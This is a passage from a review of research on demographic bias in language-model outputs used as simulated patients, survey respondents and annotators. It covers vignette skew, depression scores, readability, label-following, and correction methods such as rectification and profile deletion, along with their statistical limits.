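Docking, Sorich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They used the same 18 conditions, specified a US population and generated 36,000 vignettes. For each condition, they subtracted the real share of each group from the generated share. The table gives the median of these errors across the 18 conditions, in percentage points:

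| | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +44 | +31 |
| White patients | −8.2 | −21 |
| Hispanic patients | −14 | −8.8 |
| Asian patients | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for at least one race | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

GPT-4's median error for Black patients was only 15 points, and it exceeded the 20-point threshold for race in 12 of the 18 conditions. The newer models therefore look worse, but the comparison is not exact because Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper rather than rerunning the model with their own prompts.

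One explanation is that the models write a typical patient every time. Many people with sarcoidosis are Black women, so no single vignette describing one is wrong, and the error appears only in the proportions across the whole set. The results for sex fit this explanation, because both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex was already in the majority.

The models may also confuse how common a disease is within a group with the group's share of patients. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black people as among White people, in a population with five White people for every Black person. Three of every eight patients (38%) are then Black. If a model writes a Black patient every time because the disease is "more common in Black people", that share becomes 100%. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 vignettes and found arguments of this kind,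 with phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures. Twenty vignettes are too few to show that this is the main cause.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, tested whether the distortion depends on a model's size. They had seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Yi and Llama 2 families write 140,000 health records covering 20 diseases, and measured completeness as the share of records that stated both sex and race. That share was 63% for the smallest model, Qwen-1.8B, and 97% for the largest, Yi-34B.

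One audit of generated patient records concluded that larger models write more complete records but skew them more. The clearest examples concern sex. Men are 52% of American patients with high blood pressure, but 96% of those that Llama 2 13B invented. The pattern for race is less simple. The smaller Yi model overstated the share of White patients by an average of 14.4 percentage points, while the larger one overstated the share of Black patients by an average of 14.9 points, and its error varied more between diseases. The small models also left race out of many records, so their racial shares cover only the records that stated it.

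Liu and colleagues tested three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, and found that all three could under-represent ethnic minorities in teaching cases. Baichuan was more likely to do so than the other two.

### Simulated depression scores

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) fill in mental health questionnaires as people from 120 demographic groups. The groups combined five races, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each profile appeared both as a clinician's intake form and as a self-description, and each model answered every version 30 times, for 28,800 responses in total.

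The main outcome was the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire with eight items, each scored from 0 to 3. Totals run from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual threshold for moderate depression. Researchers prompted the models to give statistically likely answers for the American population.

Income had a strong effect in the internal comparison. Excluding the transgender profiles, for which there are no population data, the average score was about 9.7 for low-income profiles, 6.3 for middle-income profiles and 5.0 for high-income ones, a gap of 4.75 points between low and high. Black profiles scored only 0.13 points lower than otherwise identical White profiles, a difference that chance could explain. That difference is an average across four models, two of which gave Black profiles higher scores and two of which gave them lower scores.

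Demographics explained 70.3% of the variation between the average scores, and the choice of model explained only 1.5%. About another 23% came from the same characteristic affecting scores differently in different models, so switching models could still change a particular gap considerably. The 70.3% isn't a measure of racial bias, because much of it comes from income and gender identity. For example, simulated transgender women scored 2.73 points higher than other women.

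Keough also compared which symptoms tended to occur together. These patterns differed about four times as much between low-income and high-income profiles as between Black and White profiles, where the difference was only slightly larger than chance would produce. Correcting each income group's average score would not remove the income difference in these patterns.

When the same model answered the same prompt twice, the severity category changed about a third of the time, and roughly one pair of answers in five fell on opposite sides of the threshold of 10. Averaging 30 runs still gives a fairly precise group score, but a pipeline that records one answer per patient would often put the same patient in a different category if it were run again. Setting the temperature to 0 hid some of this variation. In 15 of 48 combinations of model and group, all the runs at temperature 0 fell on one side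 of the threshold, although at least a fifth of the ordinary runs had fallen on each side.

### The same scores compared with population data

Keough then compared the scores with those of real adults in NHANES, a US government health survey. The simulated scores were too high for every group with a benchmark, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. In the simulation, 18.2% of patients reached the threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of real adults. About one real adult in 170 has a severe score (20 or more), but the simulation produced none among the profiles with a benchmark.

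Part of the excess may come from the survey method. Until 2020, interviewers asked the questions aloud, and people report more symptoms when they answer privately. In the 2021–2023 survey, people answered on a computer, but the errors were only about one point smaller when measured against those data.

The gaps between groups also differed from the real ones:

| Gap in average score | Simulated | Real |
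|---|---|---|
| Low income minus high income | 4.75 | 2.02 |
| Black minus White | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| Hispanic minus White | −0.03 | 0.24 |
| Asian minus White | −1.07 | −0.76 |

The models exaggerate the income gap in depression symptoms. Their gap is more than twice the real one when the real low-income group includes people who are not on Medicaid. However, the low-income profiles stated that the person was on Medicaid, and poor adults on Medicaid have more symptoms of depression than other poor adults. When Keough limited the real low-income group to people on Medicaid, its average rose from 4.25 to 5.52. That makes the real gap about 3.3 points and the exaggeration much smaller.

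Keough concludes that the real gaps between Black and White adults and between Hispanic and White adults disappear in the simulation, and that an audit of these simulated patients would wrongly find no gap between Black and White people. This is less certain than it seems, because the simulated gap compares Black and White profiles with the same income, while the real gap includes the effect of income differences between the groups. Suppose the share of adults with low incomes is 16 percentage points higher among Black adults than White adults, and the share with high incomes is 16 points lower. Income alone would then account for 0.16 × 2.02 = 0.32 points of the real gap, which is nearly all of it. Giving the simulated groups the same income differences would add 0.16 × 4.75 = 0.76 points and bring their gap to about +0.63, larger than the real one. To find out whether the models understate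 or exaggerate the racial gap, a researcher would have to compare real Black and White adults with similar incomes, or weight the simulated profiles to match the population.

### The language of medical advice

*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) tested whether patients from different groups get equally readable advice. It used 84 patient profiles that combined four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and seven ethnic groups. Llama 3 8B wrote 500 medical questions for each profile without seeing it. The model then answered each question in a prompt that began with a short description of the patient, which produced 42,000 pieces of advice.

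American Indian and Alaska Native patients got the least readable advice in all five areas of medicine, closely followed by Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. White and Asian patients got the most readable advice. Advice for intersex patients had an average reading ease of −3.5, compared with 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men.

All these scores are extremely low. Kondrup and Imouza also report a school grade level, which uses the same two quantities as reading ease with different weights. Solving the two formulas together gives an average sentence of about 41 words for men and 44 for intersex patients. Few people write sentences that long, so the software may have counted bulleted lists as single sentences. Sentence length accounts for only about a third of the gap between men and intersex patients. The rest comes from longer words, which could include medical terms or the word "intersex"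 itself, so an auditor should remove group names from the text before scoring it.

The study also differs from a test with counterfactual pairs because each profile had its own set of questions. Chance differences between the questions should mostly average out over thousands of answers per group, but reusing the same questions would have removed them.

The largest differences were about twice as large when the researchers combined sex and ethnicity as when they compared ethnic groups alone. They take this as evidence that combined groups face greater disparities. But there are 21 combined groups, each with a third as many answers as an ethnic group. Even if the groups did not differ, having more groups and fewer answers in each would make the largest gap about 2.4 times as large. The gaps in the study are probably not all due to chance, but the doubling doesn't show that sex and ethnicity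 together have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

*Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* (Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference between racial and ethnic groups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B wrote discharge instructions for 100 encounters with HIV patients, each under four racial or ethnic labels. Of the 28 reported tests of sentiment, readability, names and word use, one had a p-value below 5%, which is about what chance would produce. That test measured how often GPT-4 named people, places and other entities, and no pair of groups differed significantly after correction.

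Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a hundred encounters may be too few to reveal small differences. They also treated the four versions of each encounter as unrelated texts in their tests, although comparing versions within each encounter would have removed the variation between patients and made small differences easier to detect. The study therefore shows no large effect on these measures, but it doesn't establish that the instructions were equivalent.

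Other work conflicts with this result. According to Omar and colleagues, Amin and colleagues found that the reading level of radiology reports simplified by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed with the patient's race. The studies used different tasks, and *Dr. Bias* included Indigenous and intersex patients, whom Hanna and colleagues did not test, so each study's findings may hold for the material it tested.

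Similar wording can also hide differences in content. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang and colleagues warn that models' fluency makes bias harder to detect. Omar and colleagues report that Yang's group found invented patient histories and racially skewed diagnoses in reports by GPT-3.5. A false history can be as polite and readable as a true one, so auditors also need to check each text's claims against the facts in the prompt.

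### Extracting facts from notes and interviews

Researchers also use models to turn existing text into data, for example by marking every clinical note that mentions a housing problem. If the model makes more mistakes for one group, it can create a disparity in the data. Suppose 40% of patients in each of two groups have a housing problem, and the model finds 90% of the cases in one group but only 70% in the other. The data will show rates of 36% and 28%, a gap of 8 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal.

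*Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding a patient's race or ethnicity and gender to a sentence changed which social determinants models identified in it. The sentences were written to resemble clinical notes, and the models had to identify mentions of employment, housing, transport, parenthood, relationships and social support. The added demographic details should not have changed the answers.

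ChatGPT changed its answer in 21.5% of the pairs, and a smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did so in 14.3%. When the task was to find only harmful circumstances, such as unemployment, the rates were 18.2% and 9.9%. In the broader task, ChatGPT changed its answers most often on sentences about social support, in 27 of 48 cases.

Neither model changed its answers significantly more often for one racial group than for another, though ChatGPT changed its answers more often for women than for men in the broader task. The experiment shows that adding a demographic description can change the extracted fact, but it does not show that any race gets worse results. Some of the changes could also be ordinary variation between runs.

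A larger audit, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), found that names and dialect both shifted models' labels consistently in line with racial stereotypes. It tested 19 models on 39 tasks, using yes-or-no questions about 211 short biographies that contained racially distinctive names. It also compared standard English with African American Vernacular English on 16 tasks, keeping the meaning the same. Researchers who use such labels to compare racial groups could therefore mistake a model's stereotypes for real differences between the groups.

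Bias also appears when models label real interviews. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) had models label interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and compared the labels with those of human experts. The models' errors depended on characteristics of the people interviewed. Simpler programs trained on the experts' labels made fewer errors and were less biased. Ashwin and colleagues argue that, since researchers need some expert labels anyway to check for bias, it is probably better to train such a program on them. Newer models may be more accurate than the early ones they tested, but researchers would still need expert labels to check them for bias.

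In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers used language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models produced about 3,000 themes on average, too many for a person to use. Grouping reduced these to fewer than 100, but the grouped themes were more likely to be invented, misleading or stereotyped. The study did not compare racial groups, but it shows that grouped themes can be worse than the original ones, so auditors should check both.

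A model trained on hospital notes may not simply copy the patterns in them. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) examined ClinicalBERT, an older model that fills in missing words in clinical text. In 98 sentences from real notes, the model gave "agreed" and "requested" a lower probability when the patient was Black than when the patient was a White man. Of 32 significant differences between groups, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the training notes. Soetan concludes that the model mostly creates these associations itself. But if the differences were unrelated to the frequencies, about 16 of the 32 would run in the opposite direction, and 21 is not far enough above 16 to rule out chance.

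## What an internal comparison cannot show

An internal comparison uses no data about real people, so it cannot show whether real people differ in the same way as a model's outputs. Matching the prompts and ruling out chance variation make the comparison more precise but don't remove this limitation.

### Equal or unequal, right or wrong

Suppose a model simulates two groups of equal size deciding whether to accept a vaccine. Its acceptance rates can be equal or unequal, and either result can be right or wrong:

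| Outcome | Model: A and B | Real people: A and B | DIR | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and right | 75%, 75% | 75%, 75% | 1 | 0 |
| Equal and wrong | 75%, 75% | 85%, 65% | 1 | 0 |
| Unequal and right | 85%, 65% | 85%, 65% | 0.76 | 0.039 bits |
| Unequal and wrong | 85%, 65% | 75%, 75% | 0.76 | 0.039 bits |

The disparate impact ratio (DIR) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) depend only on the model's answers, so they cannot show whether those answers are correct. A model that outputs 75% for every group gets a perfect score on both, even if the real groups differ by 20 percentage points.

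The error in a simulated gap between two groups is the model's error for one group minus its error for the other. Equal errors cancel out, so a model can be right about the gap and wrong about both groups. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which 30% of one group and 70% of another say yes, but the model predicts 40% and 80%. The gap is right, but both rates are 10 points too high. The real groups are the same size, but 70% of the simulated people come from the first group, so the simulation's overall rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%, close to the true 50%. Making the simulated groups equal in size would raise the overall rate to 60%, further from the true rate.

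Simulating more people doesn't correct a model's error. Hou and Wang also consider a model that gives 50% when the true rate is 45%. A 95% confidence interval should include the true rate 95% of the time. With 100 simulated answers it does 81% of the time, and with 1,000 only 11%, because the extra answers narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### Separating the label from the person

Wang and colleagues used two surveys that real people had already answered. In one, 1,000 members of Pew's panel answered 63 questions about economic inequality in 2019. In the other, 1,513 Americans answered 27 questions about national identity for the International Social Survey Programme in 2023. For each question, the researchers gave eleven open-weight models eight of a respondent's answers to other questions. Some prompts also contained a profile of 15 facts about the respondent, including race,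 income and religion.

The researchers counted a gap between two groups as real if it was at least 5 percentage points among the people surveyed and too large to be chance. The Pew survey had 1,281 such gaps and the other had 1,268. A model reproduced a gap if its answers passed the same test in the same direction. The median model reproduced 22.6% of the Pew gaps without profiles and 41.8% with them.

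This improvement could mean that the models had learned more about each person, or only that they were label-following, which means answering from the group label more than from what they know about the individual. The researchers separated the two in four steps:

1. They kept each person's eight earlier answers but replaced the profile with that of another participant chosen at random.
2. They had the model answer the survey question from this mixed prompt.
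3. They grouped the model's answers by the profile shown in the prompt and calculated the gaps.
4. They grouped the same answers by people's actual attributes and calculated the gaps again.

Suppose a rich person's earlier answers appear with a poor person's profile. A model that relies on the profile will give answers it associates with poor people, so the income gap will appear in step 3. If the model relies on the earlier answers instead, the gap will appear in step 4.

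In the Pew survey, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000–50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model, the gap was 51 points when answers were grouped by the income shown in the profile and 2 points when they were grouped by the person's actual income. Across all the Pew gaps, the median model reproduced 36% when grouped by the attributes shown in the profile and 12% when grouped by people's actual attributes. In the national identity survey, the figures were 25% and 12%.

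Some label-following is reasonable, because income predicts who owns shares. To judge how much is excessive, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression, a statistical formula that predicts the answer to one question from the same eight answers and profile. They fitted it to four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until they had tested it on everyone. With swapped profiles, the regression also followed the label, but it reproduced 27% of the Pew gaps by people's actual attributes, more than twice the median model's share. With the correct profiles, it reproduced 82%.

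The comparison somewhat favored the regression because it had been trained on hundreds of real answers to the same question, which nobody has when a question is new. But its success shows that the prompts contained enough information to recover most of the gaps, and that the language models used it poorly.

Label-following also weakens a common external check, whether a simulation reproduces known differences between groups. A model can largely pass this check using labels alone. In the shares example, its 51-point gap is close to the real gap of 45 points. But when the model represents a group inaccurately, the person's own answers do little to correct the error.

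### Which real gaps disappear

Even with the correct profiles, the models missed more than half of the real gaps, and the median simulated gap was about a fifth of the real size. For example, Black people in the Pew survey were 20 percentage points less likely than White people to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority. The regression gave a gap of 17 points, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. An internal comparison of those seven models' answers would find almost no racial disparity.

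The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, than on their attitudes. The median model reproduced 76% of the 474 gaps in circumstances but only 22% of the 807 gaps in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%. Race and income followed the same pattern, although the models handled both better than they handled religion:

| Real gaps in the Pew survey | Reproduced, average of eleven models | Reproduced by the regression |
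|---|---|---|
| Race, circumstances (31 gaps) | 82% | 94% |
| Race, attitudes (58 gaps) | 46% | 86% |
| Income, circumstances (92 gaps) | 83% | 99% |
| Income, attitudes (90 gaps) | 42% | 83% |

Wang and colleagues sorted the questions by their wording and call this analysis exploratory. The idea for it came from the racial comparisons, so the results for race are not an independent test of it. The surveys were also not about health. If the pattern carries over to health surveys, a simulation would be more reliable on whether people have health insurance than on whether they trust vaccines.

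An auditor can mistake a missed gap for a good result. Averaged across the models, the simulated gap was demonstrably smaller than 5 points for 37% of the racial gaps in attitudes and 32% of the income gaps. An auditor using an equivalence test with a five-point margin would have declared these gaps negligible, although each was at least 5 points among real people.

Models can also reverse a gap between groups. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in the outputs of seven models, atheists were more likely to say so. An internal comparison would detect a religious disparity but would not show that the models had reversed it.

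In each of the five model families tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 points more of the Pew gaps. But the best open-weight model reached only 60%, and GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, reached 59%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Pew's own twins may instead have exaggerated differences partly because Pew drew a single answer for each person, which can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous.

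### Correcting the answers with a small human sample

One reply is that a small survey of real people can fix these errors. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, call this rectification. The researcher compares the model's answers with those of the people surveyed, and adds the average error to the simulated result:

corrected estimate = model's average for the whole group + average of (real answer − model's answer) in the human sample

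Suppose a researcher has 10,000 profiles from each of two groups and surveys 100 people from each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rate for all 10,000 profiles | 70% | 66% |
| Model's rate for the 100 people surveyed | 72% | 65% |
| Real rate for those 100 people | 62% | 79% |
| Average error (real − model) | −10 points | +14 points |
| Corrected estimate | 60% | 80% |

The model's estimate was 4 points higher for group A than for group B, but the corrected estimate is 20 points higher for group B. The model still contributes to the corrected estimates. It predicts a slightly higher rate for the 100 people surveyed in group A than for the whole group, which lowers that group's estimate from the survey's 62% to 60%. A model that predicted 75% for everyone would contribute nothing, because the 75% would cancel out and leave only the survey result.

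Each group needs a separate correction. The average error across both groups is +2 points, and adding 2 points to each would give 72% and 68%. The gap would still be 4 points in the wrong direction.

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on three questions, about daily calorie intake, living standards compared with one's parents, and the Supreme Court. They used four small or inexpensive models and 100 human answers per question. They also tried giving the model's answers less weight, choosing the weight that made the estimate most precise. The ranges below cover four ways of generating the simulated answers:

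| | Average error | Effective sample size compared with the 100 people alone |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35–86% | Not reported |
| Correction with full weight on the model | 7–19% | 32–43% smaller |
| Correction with the chosen weight | 3–5% | 1–7% larger |

Their summary gives the uncorrected error as 24–86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline that doesn't use a language model. Effective sample size is the number of people a researcher would have to survey to get an equally precise result. With full weight, the corrected estimates were less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone.

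The models contributed little to the large reduction in error. Their outputs received average weights of only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates came mostly from the people surveyed. On average, the models added as much precision as one to seven more interviews would have, and at best as much as 14.

A larger test found a similarly small benefit. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 health and opinion questions from two American surveys, using profiles of about three million people from census data. The best language models increased the effective sample size by 2.6% for health and 2.8% for opinion. Conventional prediction methods trained on survey answers increased it by 7–12%.

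Such gains don't solve the problem of small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a sample of 100 people will contain about five of its members. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error for five people is 22 percentage points, so the correction could easily be further from the truth than the model was. A researcher needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. If the 2.8% gain held within each group, the researcher would still need about 1,525 in each. Wei and Zhu warn that very small groups can make the corrections unstable and the confidence intervals unreliable. Hou and Wang reviewed 27 studies that compared simulated answers with human ones, and only two tested whether confidence intervals included the true value as often as they should.

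Krsteski and colleagues also checked how a single correction for everyone changed the error in calorie estimates for individual groups. The error fell from 5.8% to 3.5% for Black people, from 7.9% to 4.4% for White people and from 8.3% to 4.3% for households earning $35,000 to $44,999. For women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. They warn that when human data are sparse or unrepresentative, a correction can fit the majority and leave minority groups' estimates wrong.

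Rectification is even harder to apply to clinical vignettes because they have no real outcomes. Using doctors' judgements instead could add the doctors' own bias to the model's answers.

### Leaving race or income out of the prompt

Another reply is to leave out race or income so that the model can't respond to it. If two prompts differ only in the patient's stated race, deleting it makes them identical, and any remaining difference between the outputs is noise. This is sensible for a clinical case in which race should make no difference, although a name or dialect may still signal it. In a simulated survey, leaving out race or income can remove real differences between groups along with false ones.

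Wang and colleagues tested this by shortening the profiles in stages:

| Facts in the profile | Main facts removed at this stage | Real Pew gaps reproduced by the median model | By the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | 41.8% | 82.2% |
| 10 | Religion, parenthood | 40.0% | 72.8% |
| 7 | Income, employment, marital status | 34.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | Race, citizenship, place of birth | 31.3% | 65.8% |
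| 0 | Region, sex, age, education | 22.6% | 41.8% |

Deleting attributes from the profile reduced the median model's share of reproduced gaps by 8 to 14 points for groups defined by those attributes, and by at most 2.5 points for groups defined by attributes still in the profile. Deleting race can therefore make simulated racial groups look more equal, and improve their DIR and JSD, while making the simulation less accurate.

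Deletion does not remove all information about the group either. After the researchers deleted religion, the regression still reproduced half of the gaps between religious groups from the remaining facts and answers. The median language model reproduced 13% of them, down from 23% before the deletion. A better model might recover more of the real differences, but it might also infer the group and apply a stereotype.

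A study that needs only overall results can leave the profile out with little loss of accuracy. Adding it brought the median model's overall results less than one percentage point closer to the survey, and a stranger's profile helped about as much as the person's own. Shortening profiles for privacy protects people less than it seems to. In the public Pew data, region, sex, age and education alone identified almost nobody, but combined with the eight earlier answers, they singled out 90% of participants.

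### Which population, and which groups

An external comparison can answer questions that an internal one can't, but the result depends on the reference population the researcher chooses. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million synthetic Korean profiles with official statistics on sex, age and province. The shares of groups defined by these characteristics differed by up to 1.81 percentage points from the resident register for April 2026, but by no more than 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals.

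The profiles were the same in both comparisons, but the dates and definitions differed. For example, the register includes citizens living abroad, while this census count does not. The register had also changed by 1.6 points in the 15 months before April 2026, so a simulation can become less accurate simply because the population changes. Song and Hong add that matching a population's make-up is necessary but not enough, because the simulated people may still give the wrong answers.

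Broad categories can also hide differences within a group. *From Minds to Models* (2026) acknowledges that its audit mixed American census groups such as "African American" with regional labels such as "Asian" and a national category, "Indigenous Australian". *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (2025) divided Asian Americans into 21 groups to study how an older OpenAI model represented their health. An audit that treats "Asian" as one group could find no disparity even if the model gave bad advice to some members of that group, such as Thai patients who need a gene test before taking carbamazepine.

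Combined groups, such as low-income Black women, are even harder to check. Wang and colleagues did not audit them because their surveys included too few members of each. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) used 15 larger Pew surveys and included combinations of up to three characteristics with as few as 20 respondents. Some of its human figures are therefore imprecise.

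*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compared simulated votes with the choices real voters reported. Splitting racial groups by other characteristics always increased the error for the worst-simulated group, although small samples explained much of the increase. The simulated Democratic share was repeatedly 15 to 22 points too low, across elections and models, for Hispanic men and for Hispanic voters with no more than a high school education.

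An internal comparison can detect whether the effects of different traits on a model's answers simply add up. If a model lowers a score by 4 points for poverty and 2 points for race, and the effects add up, a poor member of that racial group will score 6 points lower. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) looked for departures from such sums in 13 models' answers about invented Indian people, and found them in an average of only 3% of 738 combined groups. This doesn't show that the models are accurate, because the effects of real people's circumstances may not simply add up.

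### When the model changes

An audit describes the model version the auditor tested. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight hosted model variants it studied were withdrawn a month after the measurements, which made an exact repeat impossible. It advises researchers to date every measurement and keep the raw outputs.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Probable but Not Valid* warns that providers don't always announce such changes and that a later version can be worse than an earlier one. Researchers should therefore repeat both kinds of comparison when they change models. They can also rerun a fixed set of prompts during a long study to catch unannounced changes. But even if the outputs stay the same, the answers may no longer be right, because the population may have changed.

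### From an output difference to harm

A difference in outputs harms a study only if it affects a conclusion or a decision, and the size of the difference is a poor predictor of whether it will. Suppose a health department uses a model's estimates to fund outreach to every group in which more than 30% of people would refuse a vaccine. A group with a true rate of 31% misses out on funding if the model estimates 29%, an error of two points, while a group with a true rate of 40% still gets funding if the model estimates 60%, an error of 20 points.

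Wang and colleagues measured errors in group estimates but not how researchers act on those estimates, and they recommend working with the groups concerned to study which errors matter. For questions that people have already answered, a researcher can at least repeat the study's final calculation with the real rates and see whether the decision changes.
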